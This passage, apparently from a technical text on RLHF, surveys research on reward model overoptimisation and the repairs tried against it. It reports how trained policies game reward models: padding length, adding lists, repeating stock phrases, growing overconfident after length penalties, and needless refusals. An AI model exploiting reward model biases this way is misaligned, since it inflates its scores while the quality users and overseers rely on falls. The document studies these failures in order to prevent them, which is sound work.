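Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in OpenAI's language models. Fitting curves takes far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as the winner. They used those labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, and optimised a policy against each proxy. They then scored each policy's answers with the gold model.

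The reward was optimised either with PPO or with best-of-n sampling, which does not train the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers and the one with the highest reward-model score is selected. A larger n means stronger optimisation.

One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. The answer that a small proxy scored highest was a sponge out of 10 samples, but a remark about tornadoes out of 100. The proxy gave the sponge 0.23 and the tornado remark 0.90, while the gold model gave them 0.48 and −0.34.

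Single prompts are erratic, but averages over many prompts followed smooth curves. Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and initial policies, and fitted the gain in gold score, R, as follows:

Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β come from fitting each curve to data. This β is not the KL weight β in the training objective. A larger α means faster early gains, and a larger β means that losses offset those gains sooner.

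Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it is α²/4β. It falls back to zero at d = α/β, twice the peak's distance and four times its KL. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where it is β times d. It falls back to zero at e times the peak's distance, or about 7.4 times its KL. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives the team tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

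For best-of-n, the KL follows directly from n. Let u be the fraction of the policy's answers that a given answer outscores. Picking the best of n multiplies the probability density at u by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats, the unit of KL when the logarithms are natural. When answers can tie, the formula gives an upper bound on KL. KL grows slowly with n, reaching 5.9 nats at 1,000 answers and 10 nats at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the result of a later experiment at n = 60,000 well, which is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to data they had already seen.

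### What moved the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold scores and a gentler decline. For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every reward model size, and only β changed, falling as size increased. Training on more comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 performed barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of distinct comparisons from 2,000 helped substantially, but training on the same 2,000 four times gave no improvement.

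Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the reward model more. It started with a higher score and gained less from optimisation, but both policies peaked at almost the same KL, with a similar gap between proxy and gold scores.

However, KL is a poor way to compare different methods. Lambert, in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, puts the KL from reinforcement learning in these experiments at roughly ten times that from best-of-n. Some changes to a policy, such as swapping one harmless phrase for another, increase KL without affecting either score. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead, and reinforcement learning reaches the higher gold peak.

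In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, a larger KL penalty made the policy settle closer to the initial model. At any given KL, though, the penalty raised the proxy score without changing the gold score, so it worked like early stopping. This is their most awkward result for standard practice, but they warn that it may depend heavily on their training settings.

The curves also help explain what kind of error causes the fall. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then selects partly for noise. If noise and quality have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of quality on average, so quality never falls. A fall requires the relationship between score and quality to change as the policy moves. For example, a reward model that credits length still does so when the policy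 writes answers far longer than any in the training comparisons. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to failures of this kind.

### Newer models and human ratings

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with newer open models. The gold standard was a 70-billion-parameter reward model built on Llama 3.3, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The team varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with each proxy, using up to 8,192 answers per prompt.

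The peak gain grew as √(log M), so each doubling of the data helped less than the one before. For the smallest proxy, this curve explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, slightly more than log M (99.0 per cent) and much more than √M (80.3 per cent) or M (57.1 per cent). The pattern also held, with a looser fit, when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

The accompanying theory suggests how to set a KL budget, K. If quality is normally distributed across answers with standard deviation σ, the possible gain from M comparisons is at most about σ√(2 × min(K, log M)), ignoring an adjustment for how many of the comparisons bear on a given prompt. Raising K above log M does not increase this limit, nor does collecting more data while K is below log M. Doubling the number of comparisons therefore justifies about 0.7 nats more KL, which in best-of-n means roughly doubling the number of answers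 to choose from.

This is a useful rule of thumb, but the theory gives a ceiling on gains, which explains why they stop but not why quality then falls. The experiment added comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 pairs per prompt, so it can't separate the value of more labels from that of more varied prompts. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the law with human preferences or a trained policy.

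Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, did use human judgements, on summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated. They started from the closed-form optimum and derived the gain in human-rated quality for small amounts of optimisation:

gain ≈ A√KL + B·KL

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula, with A in place of α and B in place of −β, but here both constants are interpretable and a developer can estimate them before any optimisation. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy score and human rating, times the standard deviation of the ratings. With a correlation of 0.5, 0.1 nats of optimisation should raise quality by about 0.22 standard deviations. B corrects for the effect of concentrating selection on high scores, and it can be positive or negative. Two reward models with the same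 overall correlation can therefore differ in how soon their gains fade.

The team estimated the constants on 30 per cent of the items and used them to predict the curve on the rest, more accurately than with A alone. But they tested only up to a KL of 0.1 nats, and even choosing the better of two answers gives a KL of 0.19 by the formula above. In a trial with DPO training, the gain was about half what the ideal policy would have achieved at the same KL.

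Full training runs on recent models do show over-optimisation. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a proxy trained only to predict an expert model's numerical scores. The policy over-optimised it within 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and again after each update to the proxy. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust. In other 2026 runs, on counselling and story-writing, outside scores fell as the reward rose. Over-optimisation can also occur with DPO.

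### When a KL limit fails

A KL limit protects quality only if reaching very high rewards requires a large KL divergence from the reference model. This depends on how quickly such rewards become rare among the reference model's answers. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t.

Suppose a policy behaves like the reference model, except that one reply in every 100 scores 100. This raises the mean reward by about one point. If the reference model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³, which is heavy-tailed, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.08 nats. A policy that instead scores 10,000 on one reply in 10,000 gets the same one-point rise with a divergence of only 0.002 nats. If the probability is e^(−t), which is light-tailed, the divergence is about 1 nat for both policies.

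Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general result that when errors make the reward heavy-tailed, some policies have arbitrarily high mean reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies are on average no better than the reference model, since nearly all their replies are unchanged. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

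The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL are more likely to both grow large. They are more worried about training that holds KL at a fixed value, because the policy could then keep raising its reward by making rare errors more extreme.

They also tested two open reward models for heavy tails, using random text and, for one of them, answers from a Llama chat model. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed. A search for text that one of the models would wrongly score highly found only very improbable sequences. Using the best of them in 1 per cent of replies would add over 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the mean reward by less than 0.03.

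Kwa and colleagues prove that if a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality keeps rising as the penalty weakens. They suggest that in practice errors do depend on quality, and give an example where light-tailed errors average zero at every level of quality but optimisation still fails. The reward model scores very good and very bad answers perfectly, but its scores for middling answers are noisy. The highest scores then go to middling answers that the noise has pushed up, and under strong optimisation average quality returns to where it began.

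Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed failure by capping the reward, but the cap may hide real differences between very good answers. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that more heavily penalises making a very rare answer much more common. In the example above, the order-2 version gives a penalty of 4.6 nats for the score of 100 and 9.2 for the score of 10,000, so the more extreme hack now gets the larger penalty. In the paper's experiments, which included deliberately heavy-tailed rewards, this kept proxy and gold rewards closer together than KL did.

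### Choosing where to stop

Early stopping and the KL weight both determine how far along the curve the policy goes. A developer can't find the peak from the reward or the KL, as the three-answer example shows, and so needs another measure of quality.

*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested an early-stopping rule that ends a run after two consecutive falls in an outside evaluation and keeps the best saved version. The team simulated a computing service in which 60 per cent of RLHF runs got worse partway through and the rest kept improving. The rule caught 99 per cent of the deteriorating runs and wrongly stopped 1.5 per cent of the healthy ones. A rule that stopped when the training loss levelled off caught only 38 per cent and wrongly stopped 25 per cent. The evaluations have to be frequent, since testing after every 5 per cent of a run saved 24 per cent of the planned computing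 time, while testing after every 30 per cent saved less than 1 per cent. These figures are optimistic, because the team built the simulated curves to rise and fall as in the gold-model experiments, and real evaluations may be noisier or miss the problem.

Some evidence from actual training supports early stopping. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) reports stopping the training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy when a statistical detector signalled reward hacking. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred this policy's responses more often than those of a policy trained against the same kind of reward model with a KL penalty.

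The outside measure has to be independent of the reward model, and a second reward model may not be. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) evaluated policies with both a larger reward model trained on the same preference data and a general language model not trained on those data. The general model detected more reward hacking, so a developer who relied on the larger reward model would have stopped optimising too late.

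The KL weight is easier to use because it needs no evaluation during the run, and Lambert calls it the main lever in practice. But when Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained against a single reward model in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, they needed a weight of 0.2 to eliminate over-optimisation, which considerably reduced the policy's performance.

### Combining several reward models

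An ensemble tries to change the curve itself. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, then combined their scores in one of three ways:

- The mean of the five scores.
- The lowest of the five.
- The mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five.

Suppose the five models give a polished wrong answer scores of 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and all give the right answer 1.3. The polished answer still wins on the mean, with 1.4. The right answer wins under either cautious rule, because the polished answer's lowest score is 1 and its mean minus half the variance is 1.08.

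The team used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and reversed a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement among raters. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, the cautious rules showed no over-optimisation, and ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 75 per cent over a single reward model. Part of that gain arose because the single model's gold score had already fallen from its peak. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large. The ensembles require training and running five reward models instead of one.

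Ensembles did less well on real human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues found that five reward models built on separately pretrained language models worked better than five that shared a pretrained model, presumably because their errors differed more. In best-of-n summarisation with their largest reward models, summaries chosen by the separately pretrained ensemble beat the starting policy's 90 per cent of the time, against 87.3 per cent for the ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3 per cent for a single model. But pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, and even this ensemble failed to prevent several stylistic hacks. In the assistant task, the share of answers containing lists rose from about 8 per cent in the preference data to about 50 per cent after training. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another, which rewarded factual consistency, they became shorter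 and left out numbers.

All five reward models overvalued the same features, so their scores did not diverge and the cautious rules applied no penalty. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the reward models are right on average, the shortfall from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as their number n grows. If they share a bias, adding more models only brings the policy closer to the one that is best for the biased reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with an ensemble of language models as evaluators. The reward became smoother, but with long training it kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

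### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Pessimism lowers an answer's score where the reward model is likely to be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied it to best-of-n by detecting unfamiliar answers:

1. Sample typical answers from the policy.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features for those answers.
3. When choosing among new answers, measure the network's prediction error, which tends to be larger for answers unlike those it trained on.
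4. Subtract a multiple of that error from the reward.

The method needs prompts but no new labels, and computing the penalty takes about as much compute as scoring the answer. The team tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 policy and trained the network only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

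| Selection by | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | MATH-500, best n | MATH-500, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 percentage points. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, probably more because the reward model did so badly there than because pessimism is powerful.

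The penalty on unfamiliar answers may also have worked partly by favouring correctly formatted ones. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer the reward model scored highest was wrong and also lacked the required format for the final answer. Familiarity is a more doubtful guide on open-ended requests, where the penalty would also lower the score of an original story and could worsen the sameness that preference tuning already produces.

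### What a gold model leaves out

Using a gold model made these curves practical to measure, but it leaves out the hardest part of the problem. Gao and colleagues say its main limitation is that it captures only the gap between the proxy and the labels, not the gap between the labels and what people want. If the gold model overvalues lists, a policy that adds lists to everything counts as better by definition. These experiments therefore can't detect the raters' errors described in the previous section.

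The gold model also makes mistakes. In the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers was a pothole, and the gold model scored it at 0.55, above the sponge. As optimisation produces stranger answers, the gold model must also score text unlike its training data, so its scores are least trustworthy where optimisation is strongest. It may also share errors with the proxies, since all are reward models built on similar language models. Shared errors would make a proxy look safer than it would if people scored the answers.

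The two ensemble studies suggest that it matters whether preferences come from a gold model or from real data. With a gold model, cautious ensembles and a small KL penalty seemed to solve the problem, but with real preference data, whole ensembles rewarded the same stylistic habits. None of these studies tracked human ratings from the initial policy to well past the peak. The rise and fall is well established, but the KL at which the peak occurs depends on the reward model, the policy and the training method, so a developer has to find it with fresh judgements for each combination.

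## Removing a style bias without creating another

Early stopping and the KL penalty do not correct a reward model's errors, and an ensemble cannot correct errors that all its members share. When developers know which feature a reward model overvalues, they can try to correct that error directly, most commonly for length.

### Subtracting a length penalty

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for each token. Suppose a reward model scores a 100-token answer at 3.0 and a 200-token answer to the same prompt at 3.6. With a penalty of 1 point per 100 tokens, the rewards become 2.0 and 1.6, and training favours the shorter answer. This is an improvement if the extra 100 tokens were padding, but if they contained a necessary warning, the penalty has reversed a correct ranking. The penalty is the same in both cases because it depends only on the number of tokens.

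*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed how much of the reward gained in training can come from length. The study used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three kinds of data: research questions with human comparisons (WebGPT), technical questions from Stack Exchange ranked by upvotes, and conversations with a deliberately better and a deliberately worse reply, both written by a language model (RLCD). Average response length rose from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

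The team then sorted answers by length into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Any gain that remained could not come from a shift to longer answers. On WebGPT, only 2 per cent of the gain remained, compared with 27 per cent on RLCD and 53 per cent on Stack Exchange, where answers were already near the length limit. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers after training were as short as those before it. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, whose answers averaged 120 tokens, 15 per cent of the gain remained.

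In a second experiment, Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on how close an answer was to a target length. Simulated raters built from OpenAI models preferred the resulting policy to the starting model about as often as they preferred a policy trained on the real reward model to the starting model. The rates were 56 and 58 per cent respectively on WebGPT, 59 and 58 on Stack Exchange, and 64 and 63 on RLCD. Any preference for length among the simulated raters can't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text on WebGPT than the length-trained policy wrote, but won only 48 per cent of the time. Training for length seems to have made the answers more descriptive as well.

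Attempts to stop answers growing longer had mixed results. With a length penalty, the reward did not rise during training on WebGPT or Stack Exchange. On RLCD, the penalty cut average length from 94 to 72 tokens, but simulated raters preferred the penalised policy to the ordinary one only 44 per cent of the time. The team also tried balancing the comparisons so that longer answers were preferred no more often than shorter ones. On Stack Exchange, this produced shorter answers, which beat the ordinary policy's 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, it reduced the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, little better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward model still strongly favoured longer answers.

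Length had such influence partly because it was easy to learn. The original reward models had low confidence on most training pairs. When their confidence was high, they had usually scored the longer answer higher, whether or not it was the preferred one. Removing the length signal may therefore leave little else to train on.

### What a penalty can do elsewhere

A penalty can also shorten answers but make them worse in a way nobody was measuring. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each setting for 600 steps with four random seeds.

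They then tested the policies on questions unlike the training prompts, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and TriviaQA, where the model answers in its own words. For each TriviaQA question, the model also stated how likely its answer was to be right. Calibration error is the average gap between that stated confidence and actual accuracy.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
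|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (percentage points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Right answers dropped when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The larger penalty shortened answers by 17 per cent, and MMLU scores showed no sign of harm. Yet the policy got more TriviaQA questions wrong while becoming slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to accuracy. The chance that a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one fell from 72 to 65 per cent. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty was responsible.

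Lamparth and colleagues use the term reward bias substitution for cases where a language model stops exploiting one feature during training and starts exploiting another that the reward model also overvalues. They suggest that a length penalty discourages expressions of doubt because these take up words, and that reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. A separate audit they cite found that the same Skywork model rewards several other undesirable features, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from an official.

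The harm is clearer than its cause. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, of which 15 came from falling accuracy and only 4 from rising confidence. The team did not test whether the reward model's bias towards confidence drove the change, and a severe penalty might have damaged free-form answering in some other way. The penalty was severe, taking off 4 points for fifty extra tokens. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of that size corresponds to a 98 to 2 split among raters. With the smaller penalty, the changes in accuracy and confidence were within or close to the range of chance. Even with the larger one, the 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy ran from 29 to 52 per cent.

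The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Lamparth and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues, who applied a length penalty to three larger models and still saw quality decline late in training. In those models, the remaining problem was needless refusal, though Miao and colleagues showed this only through examples.

### Why a test of the reward model misses it

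A repair has six possible outcomes, depending on what happens to true quality and to the unwanted features it did not target.

| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues argue that the usual tests of a reward model cannot tell these outcomes apart:

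1. Unwanted features tend to occur together or apart. In 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for model and prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage endorsement.
2. A developer estimates how much the reward model credits length on a fixed set of answers, then subtracts that credit. On those answers, the repair succeeds by construction.
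3. The policy trains on its own answers, where length may go with different features.
4. A test that uses only the fixed set gives the same result whatever the repair does to the policy.

A small example, adapted from their proof, shows the last two steps. Suppose the reward is length + confidence + quality, with each feature on a scale where its standard deviation is 1. In the fixed set the three features are unrelated, and the developer removes length from the reward. If the features are normally distributed in the reference model's answers, the repair changes the optimal policy's average for each other feature by −ρ/β, where ρ is that feature's correlation with length in those answers. Four reference models then give four different outcomes with β = 1:

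| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, repair and fixed set, so every score on that set is the same. Knowing the true quality of every answer in the set would not help distinguish the rows. The definition of substitution is broad, however, because it counts a change in either direction. A repair that lowered quality and made the policy less confident would count as substitution, even though no other feature had replaced length.

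If the fixed answers come from the reference model itself, however, a developer who knows β can estimate what training will do by weighting each answer by exp(reward/β), as in the formula for the optimal policy. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy mostly writes answers that the reference model rarely produced.

Tests based on rankings also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score changes no ranking, but it affects training in the same way as doubling β. A repair that shrinks the scores may therefore appear to reduce reward hacking when it has only weakened optimisation.

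### How published repairs compare

Lamparth and colleagues tested two published corrections for length bias by having five reward models each choose the best of 64 answers. One, a calibration method from Huang and colleagues, fits a curve of reward against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the reward. On a set of general requests, this cut the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04.

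Choosing the best of 64, however, only compares answers to the same prompt. If questions that need long answers also tend to receive high scores, reward and length will correlate across prompts even when the reward model has no length preference within any single prompt. Within prompts, all four of the newer reward models favoured shorter answers after calibration, and in three of them the correlation between reward and length was stronger than before. On mathematics problems, calibration made all four favour longer answers, each more strongly than it had favoured longer or shorter answers before. The effects on quality were small. On general requests, the chosen answers became slightly worse for two reward models and slightly better for the other two, while accuracy on mathematics fell by 3.6 percentage points for one.

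The team also surveyed 30 published repairs. Five made quality worse in at least one setting, though for two of these the evidence comes from the best-of-64 test. Twelve improved the answers produced by a trained policy or chosen by best-of-n, but their developers tracked too few other features to rule out substitution. For the remaining thirteen, developers did not separately measure how the repair affected the policy's quality. None of the 30 projects measured confidence in the policy's answers. Many of these repairs may work well, but the published evidence doesn't rule out side effects.

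The proposed remedy is to optimise one policy against the original reward and another against the repaired reward, then compare the true quality and several other features of their answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome, which follows almost directly from their definitions of the outcomes. In practice, true quality is hard to measure, and developers can track only the features someone has thought of. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy.

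### Writing penalties during training

Dynalize looks for new problems while the policy trains, so developers don't have to list them in advance. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe this procedure:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers with their reward scores. It also sees which answers scored above average for their prompt.
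2. It looks for bad habits in the high-scoring answers and describes them as rules that a judge can check in a single answer. A rule needs examples from at least two prompts, and each round adds at most one rule that the list does not already cover.
3. A smaller language model checks every training answer against the list, and each rule that an answer breaks costs it 0.5 points.
4. A rule leaves the list when none of the sampled answers break it any more.

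The reward model still supplies the main reward. Writing new rules in the background doesn't delay training, but checking every answer takes extra compute.

The team trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on two tasks. In counselling, the policy wrote the next reply to a patient, and a reward model trained on clinical psychologists' preferences scored it. In creative writing, the policy wrote short stories, and a reward model trained on readers' preferences scored them. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench rates stories from 0 to 100.

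| Task and training | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Training on the reward model alone kept raising the reward while the outside score fell. Dynalize ended with lower rewards and better outside scores than this baseline. Its outside scores also fell from their peak, but more slowly. The final scores somewhat overstate Dynalize's advantage, because a developer who watched the outside score would have stopped the baseline run at its best point. Dynalize's lead at the end was 0.43 in counselling and 5.7 in stories, but only 0.23 and 3.2 when the best scores are compared.

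A stylistic habit can spread to most of a model's answers. Under reward-model-only training, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60 per cent. It rose the same way with Dynalize until a rule specifically covered it. Without Dynalize, almost every story eventually contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The habits also spread to the model's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. By the end of training, 59 per cent of its reasoning traces for stories mentioned the Reddit forum the prompts came from, up from 1 per cent.

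Some failures were more serious than repetition. One patient said that meeting his wife after her dentist's appointment and having ice cream had made him smile. The ordinary policy generated a question about what she had been like "on that first date", while the Dynalize policy generated one about whether the ice cream place was special to them.

Baldo and colleagues also tried correcting the reward model itself. They made about 15,000 new comparisons from training answers, each pairing a high-scoring answer that broke no rule with one that broke at least one, and added them to the original 30,000. Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy, which went from 78.5 to 78.6 per cent. A policy trained on it still improved on MindEval and then got worse, and the rule-writing model found mostly different bad habits, as one would expect if training had moved to other errors that the accuracy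 test did not reveal. The new data may have carried over some old errors, though, because the team required every preferred answer to score in the top quarter under the original reward model.

The evidence for Dynalize is limited to one benchmark per task, and language models supplied all the ratings. GLM 5.2 wrote the rules, played the patient in MindEval and judged the results, so its ratings may favour the policy for avoiding habits that GLM 5.2 itself tends to mark down. Two other judges also rated Dynalize higher in counselling late in training, by 0.46 and 0.64 points compared with GLM 5.2's 0.45, but they did not rate the stories. All three judges rated the same conversations, which came from a single pair of training runs.

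About half of the late lead on MindEval comes from one of its five criteria, which covers using natural language and avoiding repeated phrases. Dynalize led by 1.14 points on that criterion, compared with 0.19 on clinical accuracy. The method therefore improved style much more than clinical content, at least by this judge's ratings.

The rules can themselves cause substitution. Two of the twenty counselling rules penalised hedging, one in observations and one in questions. Counsellors often have good reason to be tentative, even if such hedges can be irritating. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a length penalty produces overconfidence by removing expressions of doubt. Baldo and colleagues did not report whether their policy became more confident or less accurate in its factual claims.

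### Editing the reward model's internal directions

A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and computes the score as a weighted sum, r = w · h. Changing the weights w changes which properties of an answer earn reward, without any retraining. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, use this to correct several errors at once. They collect pairs in which a good answer and a flawed one have similar length and structure, and keep those where the reward model prefers the flawed answer. For each type of flaw, the average difference in h between the two answers gives a direction, v. The method then finds the part of w that lies along these directions, Pw, and subtracts it:

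w_new = w − αPw

With α = 1, moving along those directions no longer affects the score. Liu and colleagues chose values of α from 1.1 to 2.5, which made the reward model penalise what it had previously rewarded. At α = 2.5, the new penalty is one and a half times as large as the old reward. This reversal may be useful, but it risks overcorrecting.

The team built a set of 1,203 pairs covering 13 types of flaw, many of them in legal and compliance questions, and tested eight reward models on the 967 held-out pairs. In one type, a rewrite removed appropriate caveats from a good answer. The reward models preferred the original in 21 to 77 per cent of these pairs, depending on the model. So some reward models strongly favour unwarranted confidence, as the substitution account requires, but others do not.

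Editing improved accuracy on the targeted flaws for all eight models, by 15 to 36 percentage points in the detailed results, and did better than fine-tuning on the same examples. Accuracy on the other flaws fell slightly for three models. Accuracy on a separate benchmark, RM-Bench, rose for seven models, but the team had also used RM-Bench to choose α, so these gains are probably overstated.

Liu and colleagues estimated a general style direction by contrasting long and short good answers. Removing it from the weights lowered average accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 percentage points, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7. For one model, removing the style direction alone lowered accuracy by 15 points, presumably because that direction also carried useful information.

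Nobody has yet trained a policy against a reward model edited with HARVE, so all of this evidence comes from fixed answers. The closest test is Lamparth and colleagues' best-of-64 experiment, in which the second repair removed a single length direction from the reward model's internal features. This repair, which some of the same researchers had developed, improved the chosen answers for four reward models and worsened them for the fifth. Editing also requires access to the reward model's weights and examples of each flaw it targets, and its effect on other flaws varies between reward models.

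### Replacing part of the reward

Developers can also narrow what the reward model judges by using a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. Rubrics are often written for a particular prompt. For the question about freezing eggs, a rubric might award a point for warning that shells can crack, another for recommending that the eggs be beaten first, and none for bold headings. Baldo and colleagues describe rubrics as the main alternative to preference models for open-ended tasks, and their examples include recent models from DeepSeek and Kimi.

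A rubric covers only what its writers thought to include. An answer about eggs could satisfy both criteria and still make three false claims without losing a point. More criteria would help, but good ones are hard to write and apply. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists who had practised with a shared rubric still agreed poorly when they rated models' answers. The judge can make mistakes, and a policy can learn to produce text that only appears to meet a criterion. Testing the policy with the same rubric will not reveal these problems, because the test has the same omissions as the reward.

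A developer might also use a program to check a calculation or a word limit, leaving only clarity and tone to the reward model. This protects the checked requirements, but stylistic reward hacking can continue in the scores for clarity and tone. The relative weights also matter, because the policy may still gain by neglecting the calculation if a correct one earns only 1 point and a polished tone can earn 3.

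Dynalize combines the two approaches, using a preference model for qualities that are hard to specify and written rules for known faults. This seems sensible for open-ended tasks, since the rules do not have to describe everything that makes an answer good.

### Making and checking a repair

1. **Confirm the error.** Run the counterfactual test on the reward model and on people. If people share the reward model's preference, first decide whether the feature really is a fault.
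2. **Choose the measurements before making the repair.** Include a measure of quality that does not depend on the reward model, such as factual questions in free-form as well as multiple-choice format, and blind human ratings on the intended task. Track at least length, confidence, sycophancy, formatting and refusals. Decide how large a change in each would be unacceptable.
3. **Train a comparison policy on the original reward.** Use the same prompts, number of steps and random seeds as for the repaired version. Without this run, the effects of the repair are indistinguishable from the effects of preference tuning.
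4. **Try several strengths, starting small.** If a weak penalty improves quality and a strong one reduces it, the strong one went too far. If every strength reduces quality, the feature probably carried useful information, and better comparisons are a more promising remedy than a penalty.
5. **Check the spread of the scores.** Compare their standard deviation before and after the repair on the same answers. If it has changed, rescale the scores or adjust β, so that weaker optimisation does not pass for a better reward.
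6. **Start with best-of-n.** Choosing among 64 answers requires no policy training and can expose a bad repair cheaply. Measure correlations within each prompt, since those are the comparisons that selection uses.
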